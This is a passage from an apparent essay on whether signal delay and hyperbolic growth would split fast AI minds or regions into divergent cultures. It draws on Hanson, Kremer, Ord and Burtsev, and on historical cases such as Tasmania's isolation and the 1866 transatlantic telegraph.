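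Signal delay is a better reason for moderate speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality when the delay is shorter than their reaction time. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other, because light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a subjective second. That is about the size of a city, and Hanson considers a thousand times human speed typical. In the chapter *Variations*, he gives this estimate a margin of a factor of four either way. He also predicts that typical speeds may slowly fall as the economy grows and signals take longer to cross the larger cities.

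In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 such switches to imitate one firing of a neuron, an em could run about a million times faster than a human, provided that energy and cooling were cheap enough. Physics forces a tradeoff between speed and community size, but how much of each to choose is an economic question. Henson assumes that minds would take all the speed available and let their communities shrink, while Hanson expects them to give up most of it to live in a larger city.

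One conversation rule allows a pause like that on a telephone call and the other allows no noticeable pause, so the two do not conflict. The table applies both rules to three speeds and assumes a 20,000-kilometre cable for the delay halfway round the Earth.

| Speedup | Real time in a subjective year | Delay halfway round the Earth, as it would feel | Telephone-like talk (Henson's rule) | Meeting without noticeable delay (Hanson's rule) |
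|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 100 seconds | 300 km | 15 km |
| 1 million | 32 seconds | 28 hours | 300 m | 15 m |
| 1 billion | 0.03 seconds | 3.2 years | 30 cm | 1.5 cm |

At Hanson's typical speed, ems on different continents could message each other about as easily as people text. Most would still crowd together, for the same reasons people do. The book's introduction describes many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, in a few tall, hot cities, where cooling and transport pipes fill about half the space and computers fill the rest.

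These cities would also be divided by speed. Hanson expects speeds to fall into classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, so that an hour for one class is a full working day for the next class up. Cities might separate into districts for different speeds, with faster ems mostly near the centre, though the very fastest would often live at the edge. According to the introduction, the different speeds would also have divergent cultures. Two ems in neighbouring racks could then belong to different cultures despite having almost no signal delay between them.

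### Could a fast mind simply wait?

Many of Cannell's readers thought the argument treated machines too much like people. An AI that needs an answer from the other side of the world can wait for it. It can also slow down or switch itself off so that it doesn't experience the delay. One commenter said that if a bullet took too long to cross the room, they would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Boredom and impatience are human traits, and an AI that cared only about making paperclips would not mind how long a delay felt. Another reader expected fast minds to send longer messages, as people did when the post was slow.

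These are good replies to the view that fast minds would avoid distant ones because waiting is unpleasant. Cannell partly invited them by writing that accelerated minds would turn inwards and lose interest in other stars, but he explained in the comments that the reasons were economic, since better computers at home would bring returns far sooner than a starship. The claim about separate cultures requires only that the minds in each place keep thinking and changing while messages travel, whether or not they are impatient.

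Waiting would prevent this only if everyone waited. Suppose two competing laboratories both use minds that run a million times faster than a human. Each time one pauses for a reply from the other side of the Earth, the other gains more than two subjective days of work if it keeps going. Trading firms already respond to this kind of pressure by moving their computers closer to the exchanges. A single system without rivals could wait without falling behind, while a group of rivals would first need an agreement to slow down and some means of enforcing it. Waiting can therefore keep a unified system together, but it is much less useful for uniting one that has already split.

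Fast minds could fill the time with other work, as Loosemore and Goertzel suggested. A commenter on Henson's article pointed out that Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years before the ship returned, and that a mind a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects. Other work would make the delay less wasteful but no shorter, and the minds would change through what they did in the meantime. They might also send each other less information. A reader of Cannell's post observed that repeating a computation is becoming less resource-intensive than transmitting its result.

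The reason delay would change anyone's goals is less clear. Human cultures drift because people misremember, invent and learn imperfectly from their parents, and distance only prevents them from correcting the differences. Exact copies of a program need not drift in this way. Cannell's argument depends on some process that changes the goals of AI systems, but the post does not describe one. Such a process is easy to find for ems, because they are copies of people. Hanson expects copies of one em to share a past and then diverge as their experiences differ. An AI that learned from its work could change in the same way, unless its designers found a reliable way to keep its goals fixed.

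This also weakens the conclusion about singletons. A commenter wrote that calling them impossible presumes a great deal about how much they rely on communication. A singleton could survive a day's delay if every region kept to the same rules without supervision. Even if regions grew apart, Cannell did not think war would necessarily follow, though he could not rule it out.

### Technology speeds up less than thought

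Cannell and Henson measure delay in subjective time. This makes sense for culture, since stories, jokes and customs can change about as fast as minds can think. Technology also needs experiments, factories and chips, which don't speed up a million times just because thinking does. In Cannell's example, even if nanotechnology shortened a generation of computer hardware to eight hours, minds with a billion-fold speedup would wait nearly a million subjective years for it. But eight hours is 288,000 times as long as a signal takes to go halfway round the Earth. News of each new chip would therefore reach every region well before the next chip appeared, even if it seemed to these minds to take three years.

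Hanson's account of growth also suggests that a society could be too fast for conversation between continents and still share all its technology. He thinks the em economy might double every month or so, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce other equipment, and that the speed of the ems themselves should add little to growth. To a typical em, one doubling would take about eighty years, so its world would seem more stable than ours. The economy would grow by about 3 parts in 100 million while a signal travelled halfway round the Earth.

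AI research would follow this pattern for as long as it depends on large computations. Cannell observes that ordinary computers would not seem faster to minds that ran on the same hardware. If a training run took three months, minds at a million times human speed would wait 250,000 subjective years for the result. In that time, they could exchange messages with the other side of the planet about 40 million times.

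Delay would matter sooner in work that requires only thought, such as mathematics. A mathematician with a million-fold speedup would get news from the far side of the Earth 28 subjective hours late, a small inconvenience. With a billion-fold speedup, the news would be three subjective years old, and by then the mathematician might have built a theory that nobody on the other side had seen.

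## Growth models: when separate regions pull apart

How much a late message sets back the region receiving it depends on how growth changes over time. If two regions grow at a steady percentage rate, a message that takes a month to arrive is always one month's growth out of date, and the delay does the same harm every year. If the growth rate rises as technology improves, a month's delay does more harm each time, and a small lead can become enormous.

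### Three growth equations

Let X be a region's level of technology and dX/dt how fast it rises. In the table, two regions follow the same equation without any contact, and one starts slightly ahead.

| Type of growth | Equation | Growth time | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dX/dt = kX | 1/k, always the same | Stays the same |
| Hyperbolic | dX/dt = kX² | 1/(kX), shorter as X rises | Grows without limit |
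| Logistic | dX/dt = rX(K − X) | 1/(r(K − X)), longer as X nears K | Shrinks towards one |

Here k and r are constants, and K is a ceiling on X. The last column follows from the percentage growth rates. The ratio rises whenever the leading region also has the higher rate, which is always true of hyperbolic growth and never true of the other two.

Hyperbolic growth from a starting level X₀ follows X = X₀/(1 − kX₀t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(kX₀), the blow-up date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Sandberg treats such dates as signs that the model will stop applying and something else will take over. The equation may still describe a long stretch of growth before then.

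It is uncertain whether AI progress would be hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition for it in a standard economic model of innovation. With the number of researchers fixed, a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas must raise the output of new ideas by more than 1 percent. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the rise is well below 1 percent.

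AI could change this by making the number of researchers depend on the technology. Ord starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is positive because researchers find the easier ideas first. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and AI systems do all the research, then L equals the computing power C multiplied by A. If C is constant, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, which means that adding researchers speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

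Regions can pull apart even if growth never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord describes an intermediate case of this kind, dA/dt = A log A, in which growth is faster than exponential. The percentage growth rate is log A, so the larger of two isolated regions grows at a higher percentage rate, and the ratio between them grows without limit.

### Kremer's model and the world as a single total

The best-known hyperbolic model concerns people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two old ideas: technology limits population, and more people produce more inventions. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

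Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

The amount of land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the last. People multiply until income per head falls to a level y at which population stops growing. With T set to 1, this gives p = (A/y)^(1/(1−α)), so better technology supports a larger population. Each person also has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the percentage rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two gives

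dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p²

which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. In the simplest fit, the annual growth rate in percent is about 0.52 times the population in billions. For 1960, when there were 3 billion people, that gives 1.6 percent, and the actual rate over the next decade was 2.0 percent.

The pattern then broke down, and by the 1980s population growth had slowed to 1.8 percent a year. In Kremer's fuller model, this happens because population can grow only so fast. Once technology improves quickly enough, income per head rises, and richer people have fewer children. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had earlier extrapolated the hyperbola and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

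In this model, p is the population of the whole world and A is the level of technology everyone shares, so an invention made anywhere immediately raises output everywhere. Most of the other models in Sandberg's survey share this assumption. Hans Moravec's model uses a single quantity called "world knowledge". Ray Solomonoff's has one community of computer scientists, human and artificial, whose size determines how fast computing improves. Fitting such a model to historical data cannot show how well connected the world was, because the connection is assumed from the start.

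Two models in the survey have separate parts. One, by the economist Wassily Leontief, divides an economy into sectors that buy from each other. If each sector reinvests everything, the economy settles into exponential growth at a single rate, and the sectors keep fixed proportions. The same mathematics would apply to regions that depended on each other's goods, and it gives them no tendency to separate. The other, by Bettencourt and colleagues, describes a single city. In this model, doubling a city's population more than doubles its wealth and innovation, which can make growth faster than exponential until resources run short.

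Kremer notes that a country's own population need not determine its growth as long as technology can reach it from elsewhere, "even with an arbitrarily long lag". Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions made by at least as many people. This is right while growth is steady, because a country that copies everything fifty years late still grows at the same rate as the country it copies. When growth accelerates, the copier grows at the leader's old, lower rate and falls further behind. Kremer makes a similar point about births. Population adjusts at a constant speed, so it cannot keep up with ever-faster technological change. The same is true of any process that spreads ideas at a constant speed.

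### Hamacher's complaint and Heylighen's expectation

Kay Hamacher objected that models like Moravec's are too coarse because they leave out coordination problems, competition and the allocation of resources. As Sandberg reports, Hamacher proposed a market model in which the quantity on sale determines the price, producers respond to that price with a new quantity, and the cycle repeats. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, the market may settle down, oscillate indefinitely or become chaotic. In the chaotic case, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so nobody can predict the market beyond a certain time. The model shows that a system can become uncoordinated merely because its members respond to slightly old information, but it doesn't show that regions would separate, since it has only one market and no geography.

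In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen predicts a global superorganism, which depends on regions coordinating ever more closely instead of pulling apart. He argues that competition rewards whoever can do more with less, so goods, energy and information move with less and less friction. He estimates that a courier on horseback carried a letter at about 0.03 bits a second, while a modern optical fibre carries billions. He describes distance as "largely irrelevant" to most of what people need. He expects institutions to improve in the same way, because people who obstruct each other have reason to find rules that let everyone proceed, as they did with traffic. He forecasts a "global brain", and extrapolating the growth model behind it gives a singularity around 2040.

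Diffusion can keep regions together only if its lag falls at least as fast as the growth time. Heylighen shows that the lag has fallen a great deal and expects it to keep falling. Moving matter and energy is becoming harder to improve, but he sees no clear limit to the reduction of informational and social friction. A discovery published on the Internet could in principle improve lives around the world within days. For now, he writes, it will more probably be lost among masses of less relevant information, because the network has grown too quickly to develop good institutions. He thinks a web that learned from its users could remove this obstacle. A lag of days would do little to separate regions until the growth time had also fallen to weeks or days. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, was more pessimistic, arguing that the world economy takes a long time to absorb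 even a technology as widely useful as the computer. People have to be trained and production reorganised, and faster communication does little to speed up either.

### When growth outruns the lag

The simplest hyperbolic equation gives an exact condition for when regions lose touch. Choose units so that dX/dt = X². The percentage growth rate is then X itself, and the growth time is 1/X. If the blow-up date is t*, the solution is X = 1/(t* − t), so

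growth time = 1/X = t* − t

A region's growth time always equals the time left before its blow-up date, so a region whose growth time is two years will reach that date in two years.

Now suppose that results take a time τ to reach another region and be put to use there. Anything a region discovers when less than τ remains before the blow-up date will arrive after that date. So once the growth time falls below τ, neither region's new discoveries can help the other before the blow-up, though older results may still be on their way.

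The connection weakens gradually before this. If the growth time is now T, a message that took τ to arrive describes technology at only T/(T + τ) of the sender's present level. That share is 91 percent when the growth time is ten times the lag, 50 percent when the two are equal, and 9 percent when the growth time is a tenth of the lag. Under exponential growth, T is constant and the share stays at e^(−τ/T), so a lag can weaken the connection between regions only by a fixed amount.

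Different lags would start to matter at very different levels of technology. According to Hanson's 1998 figures, world consumption was growing by about 3.4 percent a year in 1995, a growth time of 29 years. The next table is only an illustration. It shows how far the level would have to rise above its 1995 value for the growth time to equal each lag, if growth were hyperbolic from then on.

| Lag | What might cause it | Level needed (1995 = 1) |
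|---|---|---|
| Six months | Learning about a rival's advance and rebuilding it | 59 |
| Three days | Heylighen's discovery that spreads "within days" | 3,600 |
| 0.1 seconds | A signal halfway round the Earth by cable | 9 billion |

A diffusion lag of six months would separate regions at a much lower growth rate than the speed of light would. The growth rate would have to rise by a further factor of about 160 million before light became a constraint on Earth, and growth would probably hit some other limit first. In calendar time, however, the two thresholds are less than six months apart, because hyperbolic growth accelerates so sharply in its last months.

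A growth time shorter than the lag is not enough to make regions diverge. Effective compute for AI already has a growth time of a little over five months, less than the six-month lag in the table. At a steady pace, a developer six months behind continues to have about a third of the leader's effective compute, and this share shrinks only if growth accelerates.

Steady growth can still make distant regions nearly independent. An economy that doubles every year has a growth time (the time it takes to grow by a factor of e) of 1.44 years. A message to the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, takes almost three growth times. By the time it arrives, the sender's economy has grown about 18-fold, so the message describes only about 5 percent of what the sender now has.

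### Two regions, one slightly ahead

Two regions with no contact start at levels 1.1 and 1.0, and each follows dX/dt = X². At time 0.9, the leader reaches 110 and the follower is at 10, so the lead has grown from 10 percent to 1,000 percent. When the leader reaches its blow-up date, the follower is only at 11.

The follower goes through exactly the same levels as the leader, always 0.09 time units later, but the leader achieves more and more in that time. If both regions grew exponentially at the same rate, the follower would be at 100 when the leader reached 110, and the ratio would still be 1.1.

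Spillover, the part of one region's progress that speeds up another's, can be added with a number s between 0 and 1:

dX/dt = X(X + sY)
dY/dt = Y(Y + sX)

With s = 1, both regions grow at the rate X + Y, as if they were a single region, which is how Kremer's model treats the whole world. The ratio between them therefore stays at 1.1. The leader also gains from the connection, blowing up at time 0.48 instead of 0.91 in isolation.

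If spillover is incomplete (s < 1), the ratio grows at the rate (1 − s)(X − Y), so the regions grow further apart even when news travels instantly. A region that learns half of what its neighbour knows will keep up for a while but eventually fall behind.

With a delay, each region instead receives spillover based on the other's earlier level. In the first delayed case below, full spillover arrives 0.1 time units late. In the second, the delay is longer than the whole run, so spillover is always based on the other region's starting level. Both cases assume the regions stayed at their starting levels before the run began.

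| Connection | Follower when leader is at 11 | At 110 | At 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full spillover, no delay | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half spillover, no delay | 9.0 | 73 | 484 |
| Full spillover, delay of 0.1 | 9.2 | 52 | 95 |
| Full spillover, delay longer than the run | 8.2 | 27 | 34 |
| No contact | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |

With the delay of 0.1, the follower at first does slightly better than with half the spillover and no delay, but by the end it does much worse. The leader's own contribution to its growth rate rises towards infinity, while its neighbour's contribution stays finite because it is 0.1 time units old. The follower also receives a delayed contribution, so its growth depends more and more on its own level, which is lower. Every message still arrives, but the messages make up a shrinking share of what drives growth.

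Mathematicians have found the same behaviour in models of a single population whose food supply, or carrying capacity, depends on the population's earlier size. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009) shows that if the delay is longer than the time to blow-up, its length does not affect the blow-up date. A shorter delay does affect the date, because some of the feedback arrives before the blow-up. In a later version of the model, *Population dynamics with nonlinear delayed carrying capacity* (2014), changing only the delay can determine whether the population blows up or grows for ever without blowing up.

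### Models with several countries or laboratories

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the two-region argument to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The paper gives each country the same hyperbolic growth equation but a different starting output. The United States economy is now about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew exponentially at the same rate, that ratio would stay the same. Under hyperbolic growth without trade or shared technology, the largest economy would eventually produce almost all of the world's output.

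Trade changes which region is the largest. Countries that trade freely grow roughly as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three quarters if they formed a bloc. In the equation used above, a country that starts with 25 percent of output reaches only 37.5 percent of the original world total by the time the output of a bloc with the other 75 percent becomes infinite. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies already have more than half.

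Forethought finds the diffusion of technology a more convincing objection than trade. Followers can copy what leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so much of the new technology might be built outside the leading country from the start. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

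A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that secrets would become easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important details, spies could not join a company made up of software, and the leader's defences against hacking would improve with its AI. If so, spillover could fall just as growth accelerated, and regions would separate sooner than they would if the lag stayed constant. The argument applies less well to products than to research secrets, since a rival can still take apart a robot it has bought, or train its own model on the answers of one that the leader sells.

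Hanson's 1998 model suggests that secrecy could hold back an intelligence explosion. It allows explosive growth only if investments on average benefit people other than the investors, for instance because others can copy an improved technology. The model has a single world economy, so it does not specify where those other people live. A large country might contain enough of them to keep growing quickly without sharing its technology abroad, but a small country that kept its technology secret might stifle its own explosion.

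Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, has a model that deals with this question directly. It starts with a single developer and a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here a measures how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of AI research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effects die away, though progress may still be rapid for other reasons.

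When there are several developers, each has an internal figure for its own feedback and a transfer figure for what it gains from each rival. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal figure of 0.7 and a transfer figure of 0.4. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have an R of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so improvements passed between them keep growing. The gap between them depends on the internal figure minus the transfer figure, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. This is below 1, so any lead fades. With internal figures of 1.3 and a transfer figure of 0.1, the result is 1.2, so a lead grows. In this model, two similar laboratories pull apart when internal feedback exceeds transfer by more than 1.

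A fast explosion might not split, because a region can pull ahead of the others only if it can accelerate on its own. If regions need each other's results to keep accelerating, losing contact would slow them all down. Their growth times would lengthen, and the lag between them would matter less again.

Delay also limits how quickly improvements can build on each other. Burtsev shows that this rate cannot exceed ln R/τ, however much research goes on, where τ is the time an improvement takes to produce better research. A laboratory with an R of 1.1 and a delay of 0.3 years is limited to 32 percent a year, while a network with a higher R of 1.3 but a delay of one year is limited to 26 percent. At high speeds, a weaker loop inside one organisation can therefore grow faster than a stronger one that runs through several.

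Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI development. The thresholds for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human ability across most tasks) and superintelligence are arbitrary points on a capability scale, and times are counted from 2026.

| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | First AGI | First superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, weak exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years |
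| Open ecosystem, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.5 years |

The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, despite having the least research effort and no member that could sustain the process alone. Among the closed laboratories, capabilities gradually diverge. We can't tell from this comparison how much openness contributes to these results, because effort, delay and internal feedback all vary between scenarios, and Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanisms rather than to match real organisations. The delay in the model also doesn't depend on distance or shrink as AI improves.

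Regions can also separate because their growth follows different equations. *Cycles in Nonlinear Macroeconomics* (2007) considers competitors in a single market, some of whom have more sharply accelerating growth than others, and finds that they develop at different rates as they approach a singularity. A region with a better way of turning AI into research could therefore get ahead even if it started at the same level as the others.

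### What happens at a ceiling

Ceilings make levels of technology converge again. Suppose the two isolated regions from the earlier example face a ceiling of 1,000, so that dX/dt = X²(1 − X/1,000). When the leader reaches 990, the follower is at 12, about 80 times lower. But the follower is still only 0.09 time units behind, about a tenth of the time the leader has taken. Once that time has passed, the follower also reaches 990 and the gap is almost gone.

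Ord expects each pass through the feedback loop to take some minimum time, which would limit the gap between regions even before growth reached a ceiling. Growth would first speed up as AI took over research from people, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. During the exponential phase, the ratio between two isolated regions would stop rising once both had reached full speed, and its size would depend on the length of the lead divided by the new growth time. A three-month lead would produce a ratio of 20 if the growth time were one month, and more than 400,000 if it were one week.

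Eventual convergence may come too late for the follower. A region that is briefly 80 times ahead, let alone 400,000 times, could use that time to take control of its rivals or resources they need. The equations leave this out because the follower in them keeps growing without interference.

Regions with different data or methods could also get stuck at different ceilings. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, but Ord lists lower limits that an explosion might reach first, including the type of chip, the type of algorithm, the available training data and the weaknesses of the AI system that began the process. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can raise a ceiling and start a new period of acceleration, so regions that had converged could separate again if only one of them made the breakthrough.

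Regions with equal technology could still differ in other ways. X measures how much a region can do, but two regions can reach the same X with different designs, and they may use the same abilities for different purposes. None of the growth equations here has a variable for goals, so a ceiling on technology gives no reason to expect goals to converge.

Expansion into space would raise the limit on resources, but only slowly. Sandberg points out that the volume within reach after a time t is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. This grows as t³, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. If resources were spread evenly through space, even a frontier moving at the speed of light would add them too slowly to keep doubling the total every year after about 4.3 years. Sandberg adds that resources may limit knowledge and culture less tightly, though a finite region can store only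 a finite amount of information.

The t³ limit also affects how well such a civilization could stay connected. A volume that grows as t³ has a growth time of t/3, so growth slows as the civilization ages. A signal from the centre takes a time t, or three growth times, to reach the frontier's current position. When growth accelerates, a fixed delay becomes more and more harmful, but here the delay and the growth time lengthen in proportion. Relative to the pace of growth, contact between the centre and the frontier would therefore neither worsen nor improve as the civilization aged.

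## Historical evidence: isolated populations, empires and the telegraph

According to the growth models, regions without contact stay close together for a long time and then separate quickly. Humanity has been through something like this once, after the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between the continents. From then until about 1500, people in the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby had almost no contact with each other. Kremer used this separation to test the idea that more people produce more inventions.

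### Five regions separated by the sea

Kremer assumes that the regions started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre. A region with more land therefore began with more potential inventors, so by 1500 the largest region should have had the best technology and the densest population. The last column of the table gives the model's predicted densities when Kremer sets inventors' productivity to match the Old World.

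| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | – |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, and then the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with a region's starting population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this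 order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it would be 1 in 120.

Population density fits the order less well, because some estimates for Tasmania are above the figure for Australia and others are below it. Kremer's explanation is that more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate.

The model also shows how late such a gap can open. Halfway through the 11,500 years, the Old World is only about one and a half times as densely populated as the Americas, but by 1500 the ratio is 86. Australia and Tasmania hardly grow in the model, although Australia has more than a hundred times as much land. This result agrees with their similar actual densities.

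Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions by population density better than the sizes of the gaps between them. The actual density of the Americas was more than six times the prediction. To match the Old World's density of 4.85 people per square kilometre, Kremer also has to assume productivity so high that the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500, but his own figures for world population show growth of about 0.25 percent. Some of the mismatch may come from poor data and from counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of a connected Old World, when very little technology crossed the Sahara.

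Luck is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, at odds of 1 in 24, but other causes that correlate with land area could explain it. A large continent has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, more climates, and more neighbours to trade with or fight. Five regions with such different environments are too few to separate these causes from the number of inventors. The ranking is good evidence that isolated societies can reach very different levels of technology, but weaker evidence for Kremer's explanation.

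Britain's isolation was milder. The sea cut it off from the continent around 5500 BC, and it fell behind technologically. But the sea was narrow enough to cross, and immigrants who already had the skills brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

The reunion of the larger regions was much more violent. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, an article in Discover, attributes the traumatic outcome of Europeans' encounters with the peoples of Australia and the Americas partly to differences in how fast their technology had developed.

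### Did isolation make Tasmania lose technology?

In Kremer's basic model, a small isolated region can stagnate but never loses technology, but Tasmania may have lost some. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes a Tasmanian toolkit of about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Australians across a 200-kilometre strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. The islanders also seem to have stopped making warm clothing and eating fish, though the fish bones at the site may have come from the stomachs of seals rather than from human meals.

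Henrich's explanation is that difficult skills need many learners. Suppose that N people each try to copy whoever is best at a craft, such as carving bone. The average skill then changes in each round of learning by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation can copy them. A larger group is more likely to contain such a learner. If the group is too small, each generation's best carver is a little worse than the previous generation's.

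Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 adults who could learn from each other. With that many learners, a craft survives if its α/β is below about 7.3, whereas with 4,000 the limit would be 8.9. If isolation had cut the pool from 4,000 to 800, crafts with an α/β between those limits would have slowly decayed while easier ones continued to improve. This agrees with evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished.

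Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons, for example because grease on the skin protected them from the cold better than clothing did. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, nets, bone tools and sewn clothes. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

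*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They argue that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and simulations in which children learn only from their parents show no effect of population size. The effect also disappears when people copy the most common behaviour. A group that lost its best craftsmen could practise more, or might not need to because it had fewer people to feed.

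Henrich had already considered a mixture of the two kinds of learning. If people copy the expert only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change a tenth as fast, but the group must be just as large to keep them. The disagreement depends largely on whether learners regularly seek out experts. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of hunter-gatherers who learn from parents, siblings, distant relatives and people outside the family, with no single pattern.

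The archaeology is also in dispute. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review reporting that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes, the reverse of what Henrich's model predicts. The same paper reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. The planes improved over successive rounds when each person saw one earlier maker's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four, perhaps because the extra examples overloaded their memory. An experiment with paper planes is limited evidence about ten thousand years of island life, but it gives some reason to doubt that more teachers always help.

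Contact between groups may matter more than population size. In the simulations in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, sparse populations kept complex skills through hard times if groups adopted ideas from distant groups at least as fast as they lost their own. The loss of bone tools is better established than any general decline, and the small population is one plausible cause of that loss.

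### The telegraph of 1866

Isolation lasted so long in these cases that almost everything else changed too, but the transatlantic telegraph cut the delay between two markets almost overnight. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) compared cotton prices in New York and Liverpool in the years before and after July 28, 1866, when the first lasting cable began working. Engineers had been trying for almost ten years and had failed so often that merchants could not have planned around the date.

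Cotton made up more than half of American exports. Newspapers in both cities printed daily prices for the same grade, and they also recorded when the latest news from across the ocean was sent and when it arrived. Steinwender could therefore calculate how old the merchants' information was on each of 604 working days.

| | Year before the cable | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
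| Average price gap (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of the price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Average daily exports to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 | +37% |

At the end of September 1865, demand from the spinning mills pushed the Liverpool cotton price up by 12 percent in two days. A ship that reached New York on October 2 carried prices from before the rise. Because of the old delay, New York merchants learned of the rise only on October 9, and then both the local price and exports jumped.

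To check that information caused the change, Steinwender tested which Liverpool price New York's price followed. Before the cable, it followed the price brought by ship, which was ten days old on average. The previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York yet knew, had no effect. After the cable, New York's price followed the telegraphed price, and the ten-day-old price no longer had an effect.

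The two years also differed in other ways, because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Steinwender allowed for changes in freight costs and cotton supply, and left out a few weeks when trade had stopped. Another check used the weather, which made some ships slower than others. Over the whole period, each extra day of delay was associated with a 23 percent larger variance in the price gap. When Steinwender accounted for the general change after the cable, the estimate fell to 15 percent and became much less certain.

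The fall in the price gap's variance is also stronger evidence than the fall in its average. Cotton became over a quarter cheaper between the two years, so the average gap fell only from about 16 to 14 percent of the New York price. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because most transport costs depended on weight. The variance fell by about as much with or without an adjustment for the lower prices.

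The cable made the two markets behave much more like one. It also made exports less steady, more than doubling their variance, because merchants could now respond to each change in demand. The earlier ten-day delay had been serious because prices could move so far in two days. The cable would have made little difference to a decision that took a year.

Cotton still had to travel by ship, and the telegraph could transmit only what people could put into words. Juhász and Steinwender found in *Spinning the Web* that connection to the telegraph increased trade in intermediate goods, which other manufacturers process further, more than trade in finished goods. They attribute this difference to intermediate goods being easier to describe at a distance.

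### From invention to use

The telegraph carried messages quickly, but countries were slow to adopt it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimate in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that countries adopted it an average of 51 years after its invention.

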